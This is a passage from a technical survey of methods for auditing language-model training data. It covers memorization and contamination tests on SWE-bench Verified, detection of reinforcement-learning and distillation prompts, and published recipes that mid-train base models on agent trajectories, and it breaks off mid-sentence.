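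Longer endings make much better evidence. For 50-token endings from books, Cooper and colleagues calibrated Llama 3.1 70B against a matched book that it hadn't trained on. The thresholds for claiming memorization ranged from $10^{-27}$ to $10^{-21}$, depending on the book. These correspond to a typical probability of 0.29 to 0.38 per token, which is high for 50 consecutive tokens of prose. However, comparing with a single book doesn't give a known false positive rate, and the threshold would be too low if that book had an unusual style.

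Researchers also disagree about what counts as having been in the training data. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) counts a text if it shares even one sequence of $n$ tokens with the corpus, and argues that models may still complete texts that share none. Cooper and colleagues reply that near-copies should count too, since the model has seen their content, and that the matched comparison accounts for other things that make a text easy to complete.

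A model that recites a passage seems to have memorized it, but the recitation doesn't establish where the developer got the text. A model could learn a famous paragraph from reviews that quote it, even if the developer never had the book. Reviews are a much less plausible source when the model can recite the whole book.

### Why failed extraction is weak evidence of absence

Failing to extract a document is very weak evidence that the model wasn't trained on it. Models memorize only part of their training data, as *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) notes, and they don't readily reproduce everything they have memorized. Suppose a model gives each token of a 50-token ending a probability of one half. The whole ending then has a probability of about $10^{-15}$, which is at least a million times the thresholds for Llama 3.1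 70B and would be good evidence of memorization. But an auditor who could only sample text would need about $10^{15}$ attempts to see the ending once. Cooper and colleagues therefore now reserve the term "extractable" for text that the model is nearly certain to produce within a realistic number of attempts.

Exact matching also misses some cases, such as a 200-line file that a model reproduces with one variable renamed. Researchers who study code models have objected that it is too conservative, and some accept outputs within a small edit distance of the original. In commercial systems, safeguards may block a passage that the underlying model could recite. An auditor with the weights has more options, including ADRA, which trains the model to reconstruct the suspected text.

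### Recall of software fixes

Recall of details is easiest to study on public tests whose answers are also public. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects, each with a human programmer's fix, called the gold patch. Developers use it to measure how well models repair software as agents. Chen, Yang and colleagues tested how much models knew about these problems before seeing any code (*Schrödinger's Code Repository*, September 2026).

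Human experts split each problem description into pieces, ordered from broad to specific. The model first received the problem's ID and a few of the pieces, without the project's files, the fix or the tests. After each round, the experts compared the model's answer with the hidden material and looked for correct details that the prompt had not yet revealed. They then either gave it another piece or asked for more exact recall. They graded the results as follows:

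- **No valid recall:** the model added nothing specific and correct.
- **File or symbol recall:** it named an affected file, function or class.
- **Repair-logic recall:** it described the central idea of the fix.
- **Patch or test recall:** it supplied actual changed lines or details of the tests.

The four models in the study, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V4 Flash, each showed clear evidence of leakage on more than 65% of the problems and reached the top grade on more than 18%.

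The 18% is more convincing than the 65%. Suppose the first hint for the invented leap-year bug is that a date in late February comes out wrong. A model could name `src/dates.py` just by guessing that date code is in a file called "dates", and it could work out that the program mishandles leap years. Quoting the changed line by reasoning alone is harder, though still possible for a one-line fix. Chen and colleagues don't report running this test on problems too new for the models to have seen, so nobody knows how many points a model could score by informed guessing.

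A second experiment included newer problems and disguised the projects. The researchers reworded the problem descriptions, renamed files and functions, reordered definitions and rewrote some of the code without changing what the software did. Success rates fell by between 6.0 and 14.4 percentage points. Renaming caused most of the drop, while rewording the descriptions had little effect. In one case, an agent produced the same fix for both versions but needed 217 actions on the disguised one, compared with 37 on the original, because it could no longer go straight to the right file.

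Of 110 problems published after its release, GPT-5.4-mini solved 19 (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the disguise removes familiarity without making the tasks harder. The sample is rather small for that conclusion. On older problems, the model solved about a quarter fewer with the disguise. A similar drop on the newer ones would have meant solving 14 or 15 instead of 19, and chance could easily hide a difference that small.

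### Public code or agent trajectories

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives examples that help show where such knowledge comes from. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each problem for up to 15 turns, varying its approach. GPT-5 could see the answers, so a separate model checked each strong result to make sure GPT-5 hadn't given too much away. All three models reproduced parts of some gold patches or problem descriptions. OpenAI published only selected examples and didn't report how often this happened.

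Gemini 3 Flash received only a problem's ID and produced the fix with the exact line numbers of the change. Its supposedly verbatim summary of the problem was slightly wrong, but reproducing the fix this precisely is still strong evidence that it had trained on some copy of it. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the astronomy package Astropy word for word. This is weaker evidence, because the comment was in Astropy's source code until the fix deleted it, so Claude could have learned it from any older copy without having seen the problem or its solution.

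In a third kind of case, GPT-5.2 was working on a problem in Django, a web framework, and recalled that a certain parameter was added in version 4.1. The problem description did not mention the parameter, but the hidden tests required it. OpenAI traced this information to Django's public release notes.

None of these examples requires training on agent trajectories. The source code, the discussion of each bug and the human fix are all on GitHub, and the benchmark is a public dataset. Recall of a gold patch may even be evidence against training on trajectories. An agent normally doesn't see the human fix, so its trajectory ends with its own attempt, which may look quite different. The ID isn't decisive either, because the number in it is the number of the original code change on GitHub.

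To show exposure to trajectories, a model would have to recall something that existed only in an agent's run, such as a failed first edit and the error it caused. Neither study looked for this, so their results provide hardly any evidence about agent data, though they are good evidence that models have trained on public material about these projects.

### A memorization screen for newer tasks

*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 284 newly written tasks and a different check for memorization. The researchers compared agents' successful solutions with the reference solutions using the Jaccard similarity of the added lines, which is the number of lines both add divided by the number of distinct lines either adds. For refactoring (reorganizing code without changing what it does), the average was 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.35 for GPT-5.4, and for writing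 tests it was between 0.08 and 0.11. The researchers found no clear evidence of memorization but noted that this doesn't prove its absence.

They describe the refactoring solutions as sharing a third to a half of their added lines with the reference, which understates the overlap. If two solutions each add 30 lines and have 20 in common, they share 20 of 40 distinct lines, so their similarity is 0.5 even though two-thirds of each solution's lines are shared. By this calculation, Claude's solutions shared about two-thirds of their lines with the references and GPT-5.4's about half.

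Even so, a high overlap needn't come from memorization. Refactoring often moves existing code, so an agent that copies the code in front of it will produce many of the same lines as a human who did the same. An average similarity of 0.51 doesn't rule out memorization either, because it could result from a fifth of the solutions being perfect copies and the rest having a similarity of 0.39.

The screen also tests for something narrower than Chen and colleagues did. Their models had to answer from memory, whereas these agents could read the project. An agent that remembers the reference solution may still write its own because the task doesn't require an exact copy. The low scores for test writing therefore show that the agents weren't reciting the reference tests, but don't rule out that they had seen them.

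### Habits of format

A chat template formats a conversation as a single stream of text, with markers showing who is speaking. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that people normally prompt a base model without a template, by giving it text to continue. A base model that answers questions fluently may therefore have trained on more than ordinary documents.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found an example in Qwen2.5-Math, a family of mathematical base models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and described it in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. The table gives the models' accuracy in percent on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems.

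| Prompt | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 61.8 | 69.0 |
| Four worked examples, then the question | 50.4 | 61.6 |
| Qwen chat template | 33.0 | 50.6 |
| Template from DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 21.2 | 0.0 |

Worked examples in the prompt usually help base models, but these models did better when given only the question. The researchers suggest that Alibaba pretrained them on questions joined directly to their answers. They already had reason to suspect this, because Qwen2.5-Math's pretraining was known to include question-and-answer data from a chat model. The result is therefore more useful as a check on the method than as a discovery. The test correctly indicated question-and-answer data, but it didn't show how much was used.

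Liu and colleagues gave 500 problems to base models from the Qwen2.5, Llama and DeepSeek families and had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each response tried to answer the question or just continued the text. The Qwen2.5 models tried to answer every time without a template. The Llama and DeepSeek models tried to answer more often when given a template. DeepSeek-V3-Base had the lowest rate without a template, so the researchers described it as a nearly pure base model.

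Accuracy is harder to interpret than this rate of answering. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) tried 200 mathematics questions with and without each model's own chat template, keeping the rest of the prompt the same. The template lowered accuracy on all six models, usually by a lot. If templates often lower accuracy on mathematics, a model's better score without one is weak evidence about its training data. The model that scored 0.0 in the table can solve 69% of the problems, so the unfamiliar template presumably disrupted its answers. And if the pretraining data contained the MATH500 problems followed by their solutions, that alone would make the bare question the best prompt.

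In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) found that a later Qwen model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, instead produced gibberish when they used the chat format, which they regard as a product of post-training. They therefore had to give the base model plain prompts and the post-trained model formatted ones. They acknowledge that this made it hard to tell whether a difference between the two models came from post-training or from the prompts.

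The gibberish is evidence only about the template's markers, so it doesn't establish that Qwen2.5-Math trained on conversations and Qwen3-1.7B-Base did not. A developer could include millions of questions and answers as plain text and introduce the markers later. Qwen2.5-Math also did worse with the template, and the evidence that it trained on question-and-answer data came from how well it did without one.

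A fairer test for a format would compare the real template with an invented one of the same length and structure. If a base model does much better with the real one, it has probably seen that format before. It may have seen some formats, such as tool-call markers, only in documentation.

### Prompts from reward-based training

In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own answers to problems that the developer supplies. In *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (February 2026), Zhang, Yue and colleagues proposed a way to detect those problems. They studied training in which a program checks whether each final answer is right, as is common for mathematics and code.

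They noticed that a model's answers to a problem become more alike as it trains. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model for 200 steps, about six passes through the problems, and counted three-word fragments of symbolic reasoning that recurred in at least half of its answers to a problem. The totals were 856 for training problems and 840 for new ones after 50 steps, and 4,673 and 3,476 after 200. Answers to new problems had also converged, but less. The answers usually settled into a few patterns rather than one.

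Their test, Min-kNN Distance, works as follows:

1. The auditor samples 32 answers to the same problem.
2. For each pair of answers, the auditor counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other, and divides by the length of the longer answer.
3. The auditor finds each answer's distance to its nearest neighbour.
4. The score is the average of the 10 smallest of these distances. A low score suggests that the model practised on the problem.

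Suppose five answers have nearest-neighbour distances of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7. Averaging the three smallest gives 0.13, so the two unusual answers don't hide the cluster. The method needs only generated text.

Across eight models, the AUC ranged from 0.57 to 0.80, with an average of 0.70. The best alternative, which uses token probabilities, averaged 0.60. On one model, rewording the problems only lowered the AUC from 0.72 to 0.71. That is useful against a developer who disguises its data, but it also suggests the test can't tell a problem the model was trained on from a very similar one.

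Part of the AUC may reflect a difference in difficulty between the practised and new problems. For four of the models, the practised problems came from the models' own training sets, while the new ones came mostly from hard competitions. Harder problems might well produce more varied answers even if the model had practised on neither set. The AUC for these models averaged 0.72. The other four models trained on logic puzzles, with extra puzzles generated for comparison, and averaged 0.68. The similar average is encouraging, although scores in this group varied a lot. Running the test on the model before reinforcement learning would help control for difficulty, but an auditor can't do that if the developer released only the final version.

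Code problems used in training were harder to detect than mathematics problems, perhaps because there are more ways to write a correct program. For one model trained on both, the AUC was 0.69 for code and 0.80 for mathematics. The signal was also weaker for problems that had probably appeared in the model's pretraining data.

### Questions from distillation

An auditor may suspect that a developer used a certain question to distill a larger model into a smaller one, but not have the larger model's reasoning about that question. In *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (October 2025), Zhang, Choi and colleagues looked for evidence in the smaller model's own answer, because a model tends to be more certain of each token when it answers a question it trained on.

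Their score, Token Probability Deviation, uses the first 300 tokens of the answer. The model always picks its most likely next token, and the auditor measures how far each token's probability $p_i$ falls below a reference value $\tau$:

$$d_i = \max(0, \tau - p_i), \qquad S = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{i=1}^{300} d_i^{\alpha}.$$

Here $E$ is the number of tokens whose probability is below $\tau$. The researchers set $\tau$ to 1 and $\alpha$ to 0.6. The score is about 0.13 for three tokens with probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.90, and about 0.30 for three with probabilities of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.50. A lower score suggests that the question was in the training data.

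The training and held-out questions came from the same dataset, which made the experiment fair in one important respect. The table gives the AUC for Qwen2.5 models of three sizes, each fine-tuned on one of three sets of reasoning traces.

| Parameters (billions) | S1 | LIMO | S1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.855 | 0.694 | 0.617 |
| 14 | 0.870 | 0.671 | 0.562 |
| 32 | 0.918 | 0.728 | 0.649 |

In the best case, the test also identified 47% of the training questions at a false positive rate of 1%, far better than most tests on pretraining data. But the result depends heavily on the dataset, and on S1.1 the test did only slightly better than guessing for the medium-sized model. The models had also made several passes over their data immediately before the test, so a model that saw each trace once and then went through more training would probably be harder to test. The researchers say their method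 is weaker on pretraining data, which they did not design it for.

Min-kNN Distance can also detect distillation. It distinguished questions used to train the open model OpenR1-Distill-7B from comparison questions with an AUC of 0.76, though the comparison questions again came from a separate evaluation set. It works better when sampling is more random, whereas Token Probability Deviation works best when the model always chooses its most likely token.

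A confident or repetitive answer to one question may only mean that the question is easy, so both tests are more useful for comparing sets of questions than for accusing a developer over a single one. They are mainly useful when the reasoning traces are secret. Zhang, Choi and colleagues found that older membership tests performed well when given the full reasoning along with the question, so an auditor who suspects a particular public collection of traces should test the traces as well as the questions.

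## Agent trajectories in training corpora and the traces they may leave

Several developers have published recipes for training base models on agent trajectories. In these recipes, the trajectories mostly enter late in training and make up a small part of the training text. The researchers wanted to build better agents, not to help auditors, so they measured only a few of agent data's effects. The other possible traces are inferred from how training works, and all of them could also have causes other than agent data.

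### An open recipe from October 2026

In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) describe how they mid-trained two of NVIDIA's Nemotron models for software engineering. The table shows the data they used. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, usually with a description and a discussion.

| Source | Unique tokens (billions) | Share of the blend |
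|---|---|---|
| Pull requests and linked issues | 216.9 | 40.8% |
| Whole code repositories | 104.1 | 20.0% |
| Data repeated from pretraining | about 2,000 | 20.0% |
| Agent trajectories | 39.4 | 10.0% |
| Other long documents | 67.4 | 5.0% |
| Code edits and file histories | 16.0 | 3.0% |
| Build and system logs | 6.5 | 1.2% |

The longest mid-training run used 500 billion tokens, of which 50.3 billion came from trajectories, or about 1.3 passes through the trajectory data. If pretraining had used ten trillion tokens, trajectories would make up only about 0.5% of all the tokens the model had trained on by the end of mid-training.

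The collection has more than a million trajectories and about 30 million tool calls, but only about 500,000 distinct tasks, so many trajectories must be repeated attempts at the same task. Singhal and colleagues kept the best trajectories for post-training and put the rest in this collection, including some from older teacher models. They removed runs in which the agent didn't finish, got stuck in a loop, or found the solution online or in the project's history.

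They also give statistics for an early snapshot of 859,176 trajectories. The table puts three separate breakdowns side by side.

| Scaffold | % of trajectories | Tool name | % of calls | Agent turns | % of trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 19.4 | `bash` | 19.6 | 1 | 17.0 |
| OpenHands | 14.0 | `execute_bash` | 19.4 | 2–5 | 21.2 |
| Generic command line | 12.5 | `str_replace_editor` | 15.6 | 6–20 | 29.1 |
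| Gemini CLI | 12.2 | `keystrokes` | 10.9 | 21–100 | 31.1 |
| Terminus | 11.6 | `exec_command` | 3.9 | 101–400 | 1.6 |
| Eight other labels | 30.3 | All others | 30.6 | | |

About a sixth of the records have only one agent turn, so they hardly count as a task pursued over several steps.

Training used a loss mask to exclude every token outside the agent's own turns from the loss. The model still received the task, tool descriptions and tool results as input, but it was not trained to predict them, which matters for nearly every trace an auditor might look for.

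### Real tool runs, simulated tools and rewritten text

Developers use the term "agent data" for at least three kinds of text. The first comes from real tool runs, in which software executes the agent's calls and returns the results. The second comes from simulated tools, where a language model makes up the results. The third is ordinary text that developers rewrite as a series of steps. If the task were to fix a leap-year bug, a real run would contain the actual output of `pytest`, and a simulation would contain a plausible invented error. A rewrite might start from a programmer's finished fix and arrange the bug report, the affected file and the edit in the order an agent would encounter them.

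| Recipe | Agent data (billions of tokens) | Share of its training stage | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron | 39.4 | 10% | Agent runs in more than ten scaffolds |
| daVinci-Dev | 3.1 | 6% | Real tool runs |
| | 68.6 | 94% | Rewritten pull requests |
| Youtu-LLM | 200 | about 60% | Mixed |
| MidTool | 1.8 | 9% | Simulated and real runs |
| | 7.7 | 38% | Exercises and tool-use examples written from documents |
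| AliceAI | 8, plus undisclosed amounts | Not disclosed | Mixed |

*daVinci-Dev* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) clearly distinguishes real agent runs from rewritten pull requests. The real runs are about 74,000 attempts by GLM-4.6, a Chinese open model, to fix software in the SWE-agent scaffold. Three quarters failed their tests. The researchers repeated the successful runs three times in training, which raised the total to about 4.5 billion tokens. The rewritten pull requests supplied about 15 times as much text. Another language model had summarized the changes and improved the commit messages so that they read more like an agent's reasoning.

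*Youtu-LLM* (Youtu-LLM Team, 2025) reports the largest total, 200 billion tokens of agent trajectories, used to train a model of two billion parameters. These tokens make up 1.8% of the whole corpus but about 60% of its last stage. However, 25 billion of them are reasoning that a language model reorganized under headings such as "plan" and "reflection", and 20 billion are worked mathematics without feedback from outside tools. Some of the 60 billion tokens of research trajectories are searches reconstructed backwards from finished papers and court decisions. An auditor who included only records with tool calls and results would count at most 155 billion tokens.

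*MidTool* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller mixture built for general tool use. GPT-5 models wrote many of its trajectories from descriptions of real tools. The mixture also includes runs from executable artificial environments and public traces that NVIDIA released. More than half of the mixture is ordinary web pages, PDFs and code.

Yandex, a Russian technology company, trained a base model with 80 billion parameters on 17.5 trillion tokens, then trained it further on reasoning and agent data. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (Alice AI Team, 2026) reports 7 billion tokens of runs in artificial databases and about 1 billion tokens of searches. The team also used trajectories from its own reinforcement learning and text converted into tool use. Trajectories that one model generates during post-training can therefore end up in the corpus of the next base model.

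### Reserved tokens for tool calls

Developers who format trajectories with a chat template may mark tool calls and results with reserved tokens. If a base model has trained vectors for these tokens, they probably appeared in its training data before post-training. Experiments on unused tokens make this a reasonable test, but none of the five recipes includes it, so this trace is inferred.

Loss masking might make the trace more specific in models with separate input and output vectors. Suppose one token opens a tool call and another opens a tool result. The agent writes the call token, so the model learns both to read and to predict it. The scaffold inserts the result token, and the mask removes it from the loss. Its input vector would still change, because the agent's next step depends on the tool result. But the model would never learn to predict the token, so its output vector should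 look like that of an unused token. Documentation that mentioned both tokens would train all four vectors. A result token with a trained input vector and an output vector close to that of an unused token would therefore suggest masked trajectories rather than documentation.

This comparison wouldn't work for Youtu-LLM, which uses the same vectors for input and output. It would also miss MidTool's data, because Jiang and colleagues converted every trajectory to a plain format without special tokens. Tool documentation can leave similar traces to agent trajectories, as can ordinary chat data in the case of tokens that mark who is speaking. Chat data can produce the same pattern as masked trajectories if a developer masks the user's turns.

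### Scaffold syntax and tool names

The tool name `str_replace_editor`, along with the names and order of its arguments, is better evidence of training on agent trajectories than `bash`, which many scaffolds use and which is common on the web. An auditor could give a base model the start of a task and see whether it writes a correct call, leaving out the tool descriptions so that the model can't copy them. A model's failure to recite a scaffold's instructions would be only weak evidence that it wasn't trained on that scaffold's trajectories, because the developer may have masked the instructions, excluding them from the training loss.

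This recall test is only a proposal, but Zeng and colleagues measured something close to it. They tested their mid-trained models in SWE-agent without fine-tuning. The 72-billion-parameter model solved 47.1% of SWE-bench Verified after mid-training on real runs alone, and 54.8% after mid-training on real runs and rewritten Python pull requests. The researchers say the models could work as agents without fine-tuning only when the training data included real runs. They report no scores for models trained without real runs, so it is unclear how badly those models failed.

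If this holds for other models, a base model's ability to work in a scaffold without fine-tuning is useful evidence that its training data included real tool runs. The evidence is weaker for a more capable base model, which might produce the right format just from the instructions in its prompt. Failure in one scaffold is weak evidence that the data had no such runs, since Singhal and colleagues note that traces from a single scaffold transfer poorly to others.

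A model could learn a scaffold's syntax without deliberate training on agent trajectories. The obvious sources are the scaffold's own code and documentation, which are often public. Programmers also post agent logs online, and web pages contain tool calls generated by other models. A published log is a real trajectory, so a model trained on one has been trained on agent data, but perhaps only a little and by accident.

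### Unprompted continuations

A base model trained on trajectories might write one without being asked, stating a plan, calling a tool, inventing the result and continuing for several turns. None of the recipes reports a test of this, so it is another inference. Whether it happens should depend heavily on the loss mask.

A trajectory begins with instructions and a task, which Singhal and colleagues masked from the training loss. A model trained this way could train on a million trajectories without learning to start one. Some methods for estimating a data mixture sample from the start token, and an auditor who used one might find almost no trajectories. They would be rare even without the mask, because such samples reflect each source's share of documents rather than tokens, and trajectories are long.

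The auditor would do better to supply the task and see whether the model answers with a tool call. The text after the call may also be informative. Zeng and colleagues did not mask tool results in mid-training, so their models learned to write them. A model trained with a mask did not learn this from its trajectories, and might stop after the call or write something implausible.

Multi-turn text can also come from chat data, and text that alternates commands with their output can come from shell transcripts in tutorials. Tutorial transcripts usually show a procedure that works, so a continuation that contains an attempted fix, the resulting error and a change of plan would be better evidence of agent data, although people also post debugging sessions online.

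### Loss on tool calls and tool results

Singhal and colleagues measured, before and after mid-training, how well a base model predicts an agent's actions, using bits per byte (the loss in bits divided by the length of the text in bytes). They scored only the most decisive turns of held-out trajectories and masked tool-call formatting, which would otherwise have dominated the result. An auditor should probably do the same, since a model can learn a format from very little text.

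| | Before | After 100 billion tokens | After 500 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive agent turns | 0.171 | 0.144 | 0.140 |
| Held-out code repositories | 0.238 | 0.228 | 0.217 |

After 100 billion tokens, the figure had fallen by 16% for agent turns and 4% for ordinary code. One would expect training on trajectories to cause a larger fall for agent turns, but Singhal and colleagues don't give this measure for the version they trained without trajectories. Pull requests and code edits could explain part of the difference, because an agent's most important turns often contain edits.

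The Youtu-LLM Team used a multiple-choice and text-completion test for base models, in which one task is to write an agent's next shell command. Youtu-LLM's average score rose by 13.7% during agentic mid-training. Comparisons between different models are harder to interpret. On the tool-use questions, Youtu-LLM scored 64.2 and Llama 3.1 8B, a larger and older model, scored 64.1, so this score would barely have helped to tell the two models apart. On the coding questions, they scored 37.9 and 23.6.

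A low loss on tool results is an inferred trace, and many developers' models may never show it. When Singhal and colleagues removed the mask that excludes tool results from the training loss, their fine-tuned model's score on SWE-bench Verified fell from 37.8% to 27.5%. This was a single comparison, with an earlier version of their fine-tuning recipe, but it gives developers a reason to keep the mask. Zeng and colleagues trained on tool results and still got good scores, so masking isn't universal.

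Other data can also lower the loss on tool results. Nemotron's blend includes real build logs and system logs, and a command that prints a file may return code the model saw on GitHub. The auditor could compare the loss on calls with the loss on results. An unusually low loss on calls but not on results would fit masked trajectories, while a low loss on both would fit either unmasked trajectories or a mixture of code and logs. Learning to predict calls may also help a model predict results, so the pattern could be less clear.

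### Recall of published trajectories

The most specific trace would be a model's recall of an agent's own words or mistakes, which, unlike the human fixes in SWE-bench, appear only in trajectories. Some public collections of trajectories are suitable for testing this. Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned some models on one generated mostly by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Jiang and colleagues used part of another, TOUCAN.

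None of the five recipes reports such a test, so this trace is inferred too. Memorization may be weak, because Nemotron's model saw each trajectory only about 1.3 times. If the developer masked the tool results, the model was not trained to reproduce them. The auditor should therefore supply the real results and score only the agent's turns. The auditor should also ignore the original markers, since developers often convert trajectories to their own format.

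The main alternative explanation for such traces is training on other output from AI models. A model trained on other text by Claude may predict a Claude trajectory well without having been trained on it. Comparison with new runs of the same tasks, the control suggested for dataset inference, would help here too. Only details that vary between runs would be good evidence that the model was trained on a particular trajectory.

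### Response to further training

An auditor can also look for signs of agent data in how a model responds to more training. If two base models receive the same fine-tuning on agent tasks, the one already trained on trajectories may learn faster or score higher. Developers have measured this effect more thoroughly than any other trace because it is what they want from mid-training.

Each row of the table gives scores for models that received the same fine-tuning. The middle column is a control, with mid-training on other data but no agent runs.

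| Test | No added mid-training | Other data only | With agent runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singhal and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified in OpenHands | 59.7 | 60.5 | 63.5 |
| The same, average of six scaffolds | 48.1 | 49.9 | 59.8 |
| Zeng and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified, small fine-tuning set | 38.0 | 46.4 | – |
| The same, larger fine-tuning set | 56.6 | 58.2 | 58.5 |
| Jiang and colleagues, function calls (BFCL) | 39.7 | 42.3 | 47.6 |
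| The same, customer service tasks (τ²-Bench) | 8.5 | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| The Youtu-LLM Team, SWE-bench Verified | 12.4 | – | 17.7 |

Singhal and colleagues provide the best evidence for the test. Natural software data alone improved the average score across six scaffolds by 1.8 points, and adding trajectories improved it by another 9.9. The trajectories added 3.0 points in OpenHands but between 6.7 and 15.2 in the other five scaffolds, so an auditor who used a single scaffold could easily underestimate their effect.

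The Youtu-LLM versions with and without agentic mid-training both went through the same full post-training rather than a small fine-tuning run. Mid-training improved scores on five of six agent benchmarks, but the function-calling score fell slightly, from 59.3 to 58.0. The version without agentic mid-training had apparently skipped the whole 340-billion-token stage before post-training, so some of the gain could come from extra training of any kind.

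The test can also give false positives. Zeng and colleagues' 72-billion-parameter model gained 8.4 points from training on rewritten pull requests, with no real agent runs. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, a general mid-training mixture equal in size to their own raised the function-call score from 39.7 to 43.1. False negatives are possible too. When Jiang and colleagues added their trajectories to the processed documents, the score on customer service tasks fell below that of the model with no mid-training. It rose to 12.2 only when they also included the exercises written from documents.

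More fine-tuning may hide the difference. With Zeng and colleagues' larger fine-tuning set, the full recipe, which included real runs, scored only 0.3 points higher than rewritten pull requests alone. Longer fine-tuning doesn't always shrink the gap, though. In Singhal and colleagues' experiment, when fine-tuning ran three times as long, the gain from trajectories rose from 1.8 to 3.0 points on SWE-bench Verified but fell from 8.4 to 2.5 on a version of the benchmark with other programming languages.

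### Response to reward-based training

The Alice AI Team compared base models pretrained with and without agent data, giving both the same introductory fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The model with agent data trained more stably and reached a higher level of performance, but the team gives no figures for this comparison. With the same introductory fine-tuning, the SWE-bench Verified score was 31.0% before the team's whole reasoning stage and 54.2% after it. That stage combined reasoning data with agent data, so the increase can't show how much the agent data contributed.

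Jiang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning improved their models more after mid-training. On MCP-Universe, a benchmark of tasks with real online tools, it added 5.1 points to the smaller model with mid-training and 1.3 points without it. For the larger model, the gains were 7.3 and 0.5 points. The mid-trained models may have improved faster partly because the environments were familiar, since the mid-training data included runs from a family of artificial environments and the reinforcement learning took place in environments built the same way.

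Singhal and colleagues tried a much shorter run of 20 steps. The mid-trained model began about two points ahead on SWE-bench Verified and stayed ahead, so it didn't clearly learn more from the rewards. It made about a tenth as many formatting errors, in 0.03% of its attempts compared with 0.34%. Formatting errors are easy to count and might be useful to an auditor, although other training in the same format could also reduce them.

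### How an auditor could run the fine-tuning test

An auditor with a base model's weights could adapt these comparisons as follows:

1. Choose comparison models of similar size, age and general ability, preferably with documented training data.
2. Collect a small set of trajectories on new tasks, and hold some back for testing.
3. Fine-tune every model on the same trajectories, trying several learning rates and random seeds.
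4. Record the loss on the held-back trajectories and the success rate before, during and after fine-tuning.
5. Repeat the process with an unrelated skill, to see which models simply learn faster.

Suppose the audited model's success rate rises from 10% to 30%, and a comparison model's from 10% to 22%. On the unrelated skill, the audited model goes from 40% to 52% and the comparison model from 40% to 48%. The audited model gained 8 points more on agent tasks, but it also gained 4 points more on the unrelated skill. Its excess response is

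$$(20 - 12) - (12 - 8) = 4 \text{ points}.$$

Four points would not be convincing. With 500 tasks, one attempt at each and success rates of about 25%, the difference between two models has a standard error of about 2.7 points. The other comparisons add more error, and Singhal and colleagues warn that differences of one or two points may come from variation between training runs.

The unrelated skill doesn't control for a corpus rich in code and pull requests. To control for that, the auditor could continue training two copies of an open base model, one on repositories, pull requests, logs and tool documentation, and the other on the same material plus trajectories. If the test couldn't tell these copies apart, it would be unlikely to work on an unfamiliar model. A third copy, trained on pull requests rewritten to resemble trajectories, would show whether the test can distinguish real runs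 from text arranged like them.

Running the test in both a well-known scaffold and an invented one would also help. An advantage only in the known scaffold might mean that the model had learned its syntax from documentation, while an advantage in both would suggest more general exposure to tool use. Starting scores also matter, because a model with heavy exposure may already do well and have little left to gain. Zeng and colleagues' model could solve nearly half of its benchmark before any fine-tuning, so an auditor who measured only the improvement might rank it below a model trained on no trajectories.

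## Whether an auditor could detect heavy exposure to agent trajectories

An auditor with a base model's weights could probably find signs that the model was trained on agent trajectories, at least if the developer used well-known scaffolds. Showing that the exposure was heavy is much harder. Nobody seems to have published a blind test of whether auditors can pick out models trained on ordinary, unmarked trajectories, so we don't know how often they would be wrong.

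### Two definitions of "heavy"

Exposure could count as heavy if trajectories make up at least 1% of all the tokens a model trains on before post-training, or if they make up at least 10% of the last stage before post-training. Both thresholds are arbitrary. The table compares two hypothetical developers, who each pretrain on ten trillion tokens and mid-train on another 500 billion.

| | Trajectory tokens in pretraining | Trajectory tokens in mid-training | Share of all tokens | Share of the last stage |
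|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 0 | 50 billion | 0.5% | 10% |
| Developer B | 200 billion | 5 billion | 2.0% | 1% |

Agent trajectories make up a large share of developer A's last training stage but a small share of all its training tokens. A's mid-training resembles the Nemotron recipe. The reverse is true of developer B, which uses four times as many trajectory tokens as A. Many tests would probably still flag A more readily, because models tend to remember late training data better.

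Neither definition counts post-training, which can contain even more agent data. Singhal and colleagues fine-tuned their models for 100 billion tokens on about 430,000 agent trajectories before comparing them, twice as many trajectory tokens as in their longest mid-training run. Reinforcement learning can add a similar amount. Their short reinforcement learning run used 4,096 attempts per step, and at that rate 1,000 steps of 20,000-token attempts would produce about 82 billion tokens. Few people would doubt that a model sold as a coding agent has trained on agent tasks at some point, but it is harder to tell what it trained on before post-training.

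### The argument for detection

An auditor who claims to have detected heavy exposure relies on five premises:

1. Training on trajectories leaves measurable traces.
2. Other training does not leave the same traces.
3. The traces survive later training.
4. The auditor's access is enough to reveal them.
5. The traces get stronger as the amount of trajectory data increases.

An auditor who only wants to show that the model trained on some trajectories can do without the premise about amount.

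### Whether trajectories leave traces

The clearest evidence comes from an experiment with tool names. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, gave agents two names for every tool, the one used in the training trajectories and a synonym. Both names did exactly the same thing. If an agent uses the old name $n_{\text{old}}$ times and the new one $n_{\text{new}}$ times in each of $K$ tasks, its interface reliance is

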